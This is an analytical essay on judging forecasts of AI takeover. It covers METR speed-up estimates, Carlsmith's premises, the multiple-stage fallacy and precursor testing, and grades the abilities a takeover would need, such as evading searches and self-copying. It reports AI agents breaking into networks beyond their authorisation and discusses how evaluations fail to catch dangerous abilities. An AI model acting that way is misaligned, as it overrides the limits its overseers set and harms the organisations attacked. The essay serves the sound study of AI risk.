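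The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They deserve credit for publishing that number, but it shows that their model was badly wrong about the feedback it was built to predict.

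The new estimate may be wrong as well. Infobae reports that METR's full range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, AI alone produced a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that replaces researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%.

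### Selection, grading and interests

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, so the replies may not represent the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused an earlier invitation because he thought many questions were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate the concern. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because they publish less, and they may expect faster progress than most. It is impossible to tell from the replies which effect is larger.

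How a question is asked also affects how worried researchers appear. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, since researchers can take existential risk seriously and still be more concerned about something else.

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose lenient criteria, but publishing grades is still better than the usual practice of publishing none. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction, a reader can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good, because a forecaster could score 90% by making only safe predictions, such as that large companies will release new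 models. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, may have graded itself too harshly on how much AI speeds up research. According to a comment on its blog, apparently by one of the authors (AI Futures Project (2026)), the original forecast started from too high an estimate for early 2025, which made later progress look smaller than it was.

Money and politics give both sides reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic invited METR to study its research while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and evidence of fast progress could attract investors. On the other side, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed with the call for a slowdown described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

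In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the power of large technology companies and helps inflate an investment bubble. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. His evidence for slowing progress is also weak. Yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. His claim that nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement was fair in November 2025. METR's later finding doesn't contradict it, because people at Anthropic still direct the work.

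### From benchmark scores to unprecedented events

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is a much weaker reason to trust someone's forecast of an AI takeover than to trust their next benchmark forecast, because people with opposite views about the long run can be equally accurate in the short run. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups disagreed mainly about what high scores would lead to, which the 2025 results couldn't settle.

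Surveys can test this disagreement if they ask what would follow from a particular result. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would happen in research and society after each of several hypothetical test results. If one of those results occurs, everyone can check whose predictions were better. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but questions like these would provide evidence about how benchmark results relate to real-world effects, which most surveys don't ask about.

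Time without a takeover provides little evidence by itself about the risk. Suppose one person gives a takeover by 2050 a 30% chance and another gives it 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 24 years. The first person would then expect a 98.5% chance of no takeover in any single year, and the second 99.96%. Even ten years without a takeover would have an 86% chance under the first forecast, so they would be only weak evidence against it. No AI has ever taken over a society, and there are no comparable cases from which to calculate a base rate.

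A forecast with a near deadline is easier to test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If development continues at full speed and no takeover happens within a year, that would count against Christiano's forecast to the extent that he thought a takeover likely and not merely possible. But he also calls for a pause, and if companies agreed to one, a year without a takeover would no longer be a fair test.

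## How to take a forecast apart, worked through for world-dominating planning

The people best qualified to make a forecast can still get it badly wrong. In 1955 four leading computing researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as making machines use language and form abstractions. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's early optimism would fade. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that by any reasonable measure the Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable, yet Dreyfus was right.

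They recommend examining what a prediction claims and assumes, and relying on the forecaster's judgement only for what remains. To avoid being swayed by a famous name, a reader can imagine that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, made the prediction and check whether it still seems convincing. The procedure below combines their advice with the maturity grades.

1. State the forecast as a system, a task, an opposition, a success rate and a date.
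2. List the capabilities it needs and grade each one.
3. Mark every extrapolation by type: time, task length, setting or kind of ability.
4. Ask whether the trend behind the forecast measures the feared ability.
5. Check how the steps depend on one another before multiplying any probabilities.
6. Name an observation that would change the grade.

### Stating the forecast

"AI could take over the world" is too vague to test. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four types of prediction. Some give a date or an outcome, such as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what will follow if certain conditions hold, and plans predict that a particular method will work. The rest are general claims about the field, such as that nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge. Takeover forecasts often combine several types. *AI 2027* gives dates for its research systems, but its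 takeover is a scenario that depends on those systems being built. A reader could find the scenario plausible and still reject the dates.

Rewording a claim so that evidence could refute it often shows how little the claim rules out. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This would still allow a program that beats every person in every situation people will ever face, so it is a weaker case against superhuman AI than it sounds.

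For world-dominating planning, a full statement might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One developer's best AI, running as many copies as its computers allow |
| Task | Gain control over every major government and keep it for ten years |
| Opposition | Governments, companies and armed groups that discover the plan partway through and have AI a few months behind |
| Success rate | At least 50% on the first attempt |
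| Date | End of 2030 |

These values are only an illustration. Ten years stands in for "lasting" because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, no finite period of observation can establish that a loss is permanent. The difficulty depends heavily on the opposition, since an AI that nobody noticed until it had won would have a far easier task. The success rate matters too, because an AI with a 5% chance of success would still alarm any government, even though it would make this forecast false.

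The statement is also purely about capability. Whether the AI would try to take over is a question of propensity and needs its own evidence.

### Grading what the plan needs

The next table covers Bostrom's six superpowers and RAND's requirements for extinction, except for the objective, which is a propensity.

| Capability | Grade | Best evidence | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a fully described world | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formal planning tasks | Planning when nobody has listed the possible actions and their effects |
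| Learning how an unfamiliar situation works | 2 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on small games with unexplained rules | Situations in which opponents change the rules |
| Outmanoeuvring opponents | 2 | Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people in an online Diplomacy league | Beating experienced teams that unite against the AI |
| Predicting public events | 4 | Mantic's system came fourth in a forecasting cup | Predicting how people will respond to the AI's own moves |
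| Running a project for months | 4 | A Claude model ran a small office shop | Coping with people who seriously try to ruin the project |
| Breaking into networks | 4 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Entering and holding networks that a state defends |
| Seizing industrial control systems | 3 | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attacks on a mock industrial network | A real plant with active defenders and manual controls |
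| Coordinating many copies | 4 | About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack | Working together in secret for months |
| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Models passed over 60% of tests of the separate skills | Using all the skills in turn and paying for the computers |
| Hiding from a determined search | 1 | None, since OpenAI's staff overlooked agents that hardly hid | Any success against people who are looking |
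| Changing strangers' opinions | 3 | AI out-persuaded champion debaters in written conversations | Large effects that last and survive a reply |
| Recruiting knowing accomplices | 1 | None, since small donations to charity are the closest test | People who take serious risks and keep the secret |
| Guiding dangerous laboratory work | 2 | AI outscored most virologists on written questions | A clear benefit in a laboratory trial |
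| Speeding up AI research without more people or chips | 1 | Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast, with people in charge | Acceleration that sustains itself |
| Running industry without people | 1 | Robots do fixed factory tasks, but people repair them | Machines that maintain and replace all the machines |
| **World-dominating planning as a whole** | **1** | General arguments about speed, copying and search | A test of the abilities together against organised opposition |

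Some of these grades are debatable because they depend on how broadly one defines the capability. Cicero would get grade 4 for playing Diplomacy online, since it did that against real people, but the same result is a component test if the capability is outmanoeuvring opponents in general.

To grade the whole plan, it's more useful to ask which abilities it can't do without than to average the rows. The average is 2.4, but it is meaningless because the grades only show order and a plan can fail for lack of a single ability. An AI that a government had put in charge of its army wouldn't need to hide. Helpers who didn't know what they were working on could replace knowing accomplices, and an AI that kept human engineers in their jobs could wait decades for industry that runs without people. But every version of the plan needs the ability to outmanoeuvre organised opponents, because the definition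 of a takeover includes human resistance. AI has shown only a much easier form of that ability, and nobody has tested that ability together with the others.

The table also leaves out advantages that aren't abilities. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people owe their power mostly to their society's knowledge and cooperation, and much less to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to match a weapons project that employed a hundred thousand people.

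Grace accepts that AI could probably absorb humanity's written knowledge and coordinate better than people do, so the argument is weaker when applied to millions of AI copies. But people could still refuse those copies money, legal rights and positions of authority. People also have AI tools of their own, so an AI would have a smaller advantage over its real opponents than over an unaided person. A takeover forecast therefore has to explain how the AI would get resources, as well as how clever it would be.

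### Marking the extrapolations

Consider an argument from METR's trend. A model could complete 16-hour tasks in April 2026, and this time horizon doubles about every four months, so AI will be able to plan a takeover by the end of 2030. The argument contains all four types of extrapolation:

| Type | What researchers measured | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Models released up to April 2026 | Models of late 2030 |
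| Task length | About 16 hours | A long campaign and ten years of control |
| Setting | Tasks with clear goals that a program can score | A world that changes in response to the plan |
| Kind of ability | Mostly software work | Strategy against people who resist |

If the trend continued, AI would easily reach the required task length. There is time for 14 doublings by the end of 2030, which would turn 16 hours into about 262,000, or 131 working years. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, it would pass three working years by then. But however many doublings we assume, we can't extrapolate to the required setting or kind of ability, because the trend contains no measurements of either. The impressive figure for task length can make the argument look more complete than it is.

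One way to check whether a trend measures the feared ability is to ask whether the measured quantity could double while that ability stayed the same. Time horizons could, because METR's tasks contain no opponents. A score for staying hidden in a network while a skilled team searched for the intruder would be a better measure, because it could hardly double unless the AI improved at a skill that a secret takeover needs.

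Armstrong and colleagues also suggest asking whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson predicted the next great economic transformation from the dates of earlier ones, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But those dates would have been different if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Moore's law would more likely have held, though it may depend on a free market. Time horizons might have grown more slowly if developers hadn't started training models to reason at length around 2024, so a forecast that uses the recent rate depends on developers continuing to find methods as good as that one.

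The reliability of a forecast also depends on whether the remaining work needs what Armstrong and colleagues call grind or insight. Grind means putting more effort into a problem that people are confident effort will eventually solve, and they can predict its pace fairly well. Insight means finding an unexpected idea. For example, nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, however many people work on it. Getting AI to complete longer software tasks may need mostly grind. Getting it to learn how to defeat organised opposition from very few examples may need an insight, and if it does, there is little basis for predicting either 2030 or 2100.

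Sienicki and Sienicki sort claims more roughly, into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes. The break-in at Hugging Face is an observed mechanism. A larger break-in at a better-defended company is a plausible extrapolation, and a permanent loss of human control is an existential outcome. They stress that each step from one category to the next needs its own argument, because evidence for a break-in doesn't automatically support everything that might follow from it.

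### Carlsmith's six premises

Some writers give each step of a forecast a probability and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Carlsmith does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considers the claim that by 2070 power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divides the claim into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

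| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that wouldn't seek power than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
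| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No premise is specifically about world-dominating planning. Premise 1 requires much less, since the AI only has to outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Its 65% is therefore not the chance that AI will be able to take over. Premise 5 covers the ability to overcome human resistance, but it also depends on how well people respond and allows many systems to act separately. Carlsmith puts premise 5 at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from defeating humanity.

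The result is very sensitive to these judgements. If the first five probabilities were all ten percentage points higher, it would be 12%, and if they were all ten points lower, 1.8%. Few people could defend their estimate of any one premise to within ten points. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates himself, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

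In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the separate premises with it, so readers can't tell which of them had changed. The size of the increase isn't surprising, because someone who now considers the first two premises certain and leaves the other four unchanged also gets about 10%.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Yudkowsky objects that this kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains that Silver thought Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's method then implied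 a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Silver's arithmetic was correct, but a candidate who has passed four stages has shown that he is stronger than most people thought, so his chances at the fifth should go up. Forecasters find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if every earlier step had already happened.

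People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, which pushes the total down as the number of steps grows. Suppose every step has a 90% chance but a cautious forecaster says 80%. The forecaster then gets 51% instead of 73% for three steps, and 7% instead of 28% for twelve. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* adds that such calculations are superficially convincing because moderate probabilities seem reasonable.

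The conclusion can also come true in ways the steps leave out. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his figure as a lower limit. To test whether the number of steps had distorted his answer, he redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep the two versions consistent.

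His defence of using several steps is more persuasive. Some events do need many things to go right, and a forecaster who directly guesses how likely the conclusion is may not notice how many. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* mentions the opposite error, failing to multiply the chances of independent events at all.

Adding up many possible routes can also mislead, by making the forecast too high. If an AI had ten independent ways to take over, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 40%. But if all ten required the ability to defeat organised opposition, and there were only a 5% chance that the AI had that ability, the chance of a takeover by any of them couldn't exceed 5%. Hacking, nanotechnology and persuasion may look like separate routes and still depend on the same ability.

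The order and side effects of the steps also matter. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of breaking into a network and a 50% chance of staying hidden there. If the two steps are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If one underlying skill decides both, the figure could be as high as 50%. If a successful break-in always alerted the defenders, it would be zero. A takeover plan probably contains both kinds of dependence, because a more capable AI would do better at every step, but each visible success would give people a reason to unite against it.

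Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject a single multiplication for all AI risks, since different things would have to go wrong for an AI acting alone, a criminal using AI or a careless company to cause harm. They propose measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or the chance that they stop it once detected. The Hugging Face attack gives one data point for each. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing, then stopped the tests within about a day. One case can't establish a rate, but companies could collect many more by staging such incidents as exercises.

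### Precursor tests

The last step is to name an observation that would change the grade. For world-dominating planning, grade 2 would require models to show the missing abilities separately, for instance by staying hidden from a skilled team searching for them. Grade 3 would require them to win long, realistic exercises against experienced human teams. Waiting for grade 4 would be unsafe, because by then an AI would have won control over people somewhere in the real world.

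Developers try to solve this problem by testing for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which evaluators consider how a future model could cause harm and which weaker abilities it would need. They then design tasks that stand in for those abilities and try to get current models to do them. If a model succeeds, the developer stops work on it or keeps it from users until stronger precautions are in place. For a secret takeover, a suitable precursor might be keeping one unauthorised copy running for a week while a security team looks for it.

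*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, explains how such warnings can fail. One way is that a developer tests too rarely. Suppose a precursor appears three months before the dangerous ability, and the developer tests every six months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, there is a 50% chance that a test falls within those three months. If faster progress cut the three months to six weeks, the chance would be 25%.

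The dangerous ability may also emerge without the expected precursor appearing first. A single improvement in training could produce both at once, or the model might reach the same result by a route that doesn't need the precursor. For example, an AI that gained power by making itself useful to officials would pass a test for whether it secretly copies itself.

The warning can also fail if progress is sudden, which can happen without a new model. In one hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A precursor test run with the weaker tools would have missed most of what the model could do.

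Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Still, when a model fails a well-resourced test, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. If the best models kept losing to prepared human opponents while their scores on other tests rose, a takeover by 2030 would become less plausible.

Precursors can also appear in time and still not help. In the hacking case, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. A precursor test therefore needs a rule, agreed in advance, about who will stop what when a model passes it.

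### Another break-in compared with an AI takeover

Two forecasts about the end of 2027 show how much the procedure's results can vary. The first is that AI agents will again break into a company's live network without anyone ordering them to. The system would be agents built on the leading models, and the opposition would be ordinary security staff who weren't expecting an attack. The required success rate is low, since one confirmed case among a very large number of agents would be enough.

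This forecast rests mostly on demonstrated behaviour. OpenAI's agents have already done what it predicts, and Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The forecast extrapolates about a year ahead and hardly at all in task length, setting or kind of ability. The main uncertainties are how inclined models will be to do this and how people will act. Developers might repair their tests and stop rewarding models for getting around restrictions, or a company might never disclose an incident. A year of close outside monitoring without a case would be good evidence that these changes had worked, though it wouldn't show that the models had lost the ability.

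The other forecast is the darker ending of *AI 2027*, if one reads it as a prediction that a superintelligence will exist by then and be able to defeat humanity. It starts from measurements, including time horizons and, more recently, the speed of AI research at Anthropic. It then requires AI that does research better than any person, feedback strong enough to turn that AI into a superintelligence, and the superintelligence's ability to overcome organised resistance. The dates for the first two depend on judgements about how much AI will speed up research, and no measured trend supports the third.

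Each step of this forecast therefore has less evidence behind it than the one before, and different results would support different steps. If research at Anthropic kept accelerating while its supply of chips stayed the same, the case for an early superintelligence would be much stronger. The case that such a system could defeat humanity would hardly change, because faster research is little evidence of how the system would do against opponents. The most useful evidence of that would be a model that kept beating prepared human teams, and a forecaster who expects a takeover by the end of 2027 should expect to see such a model soon.
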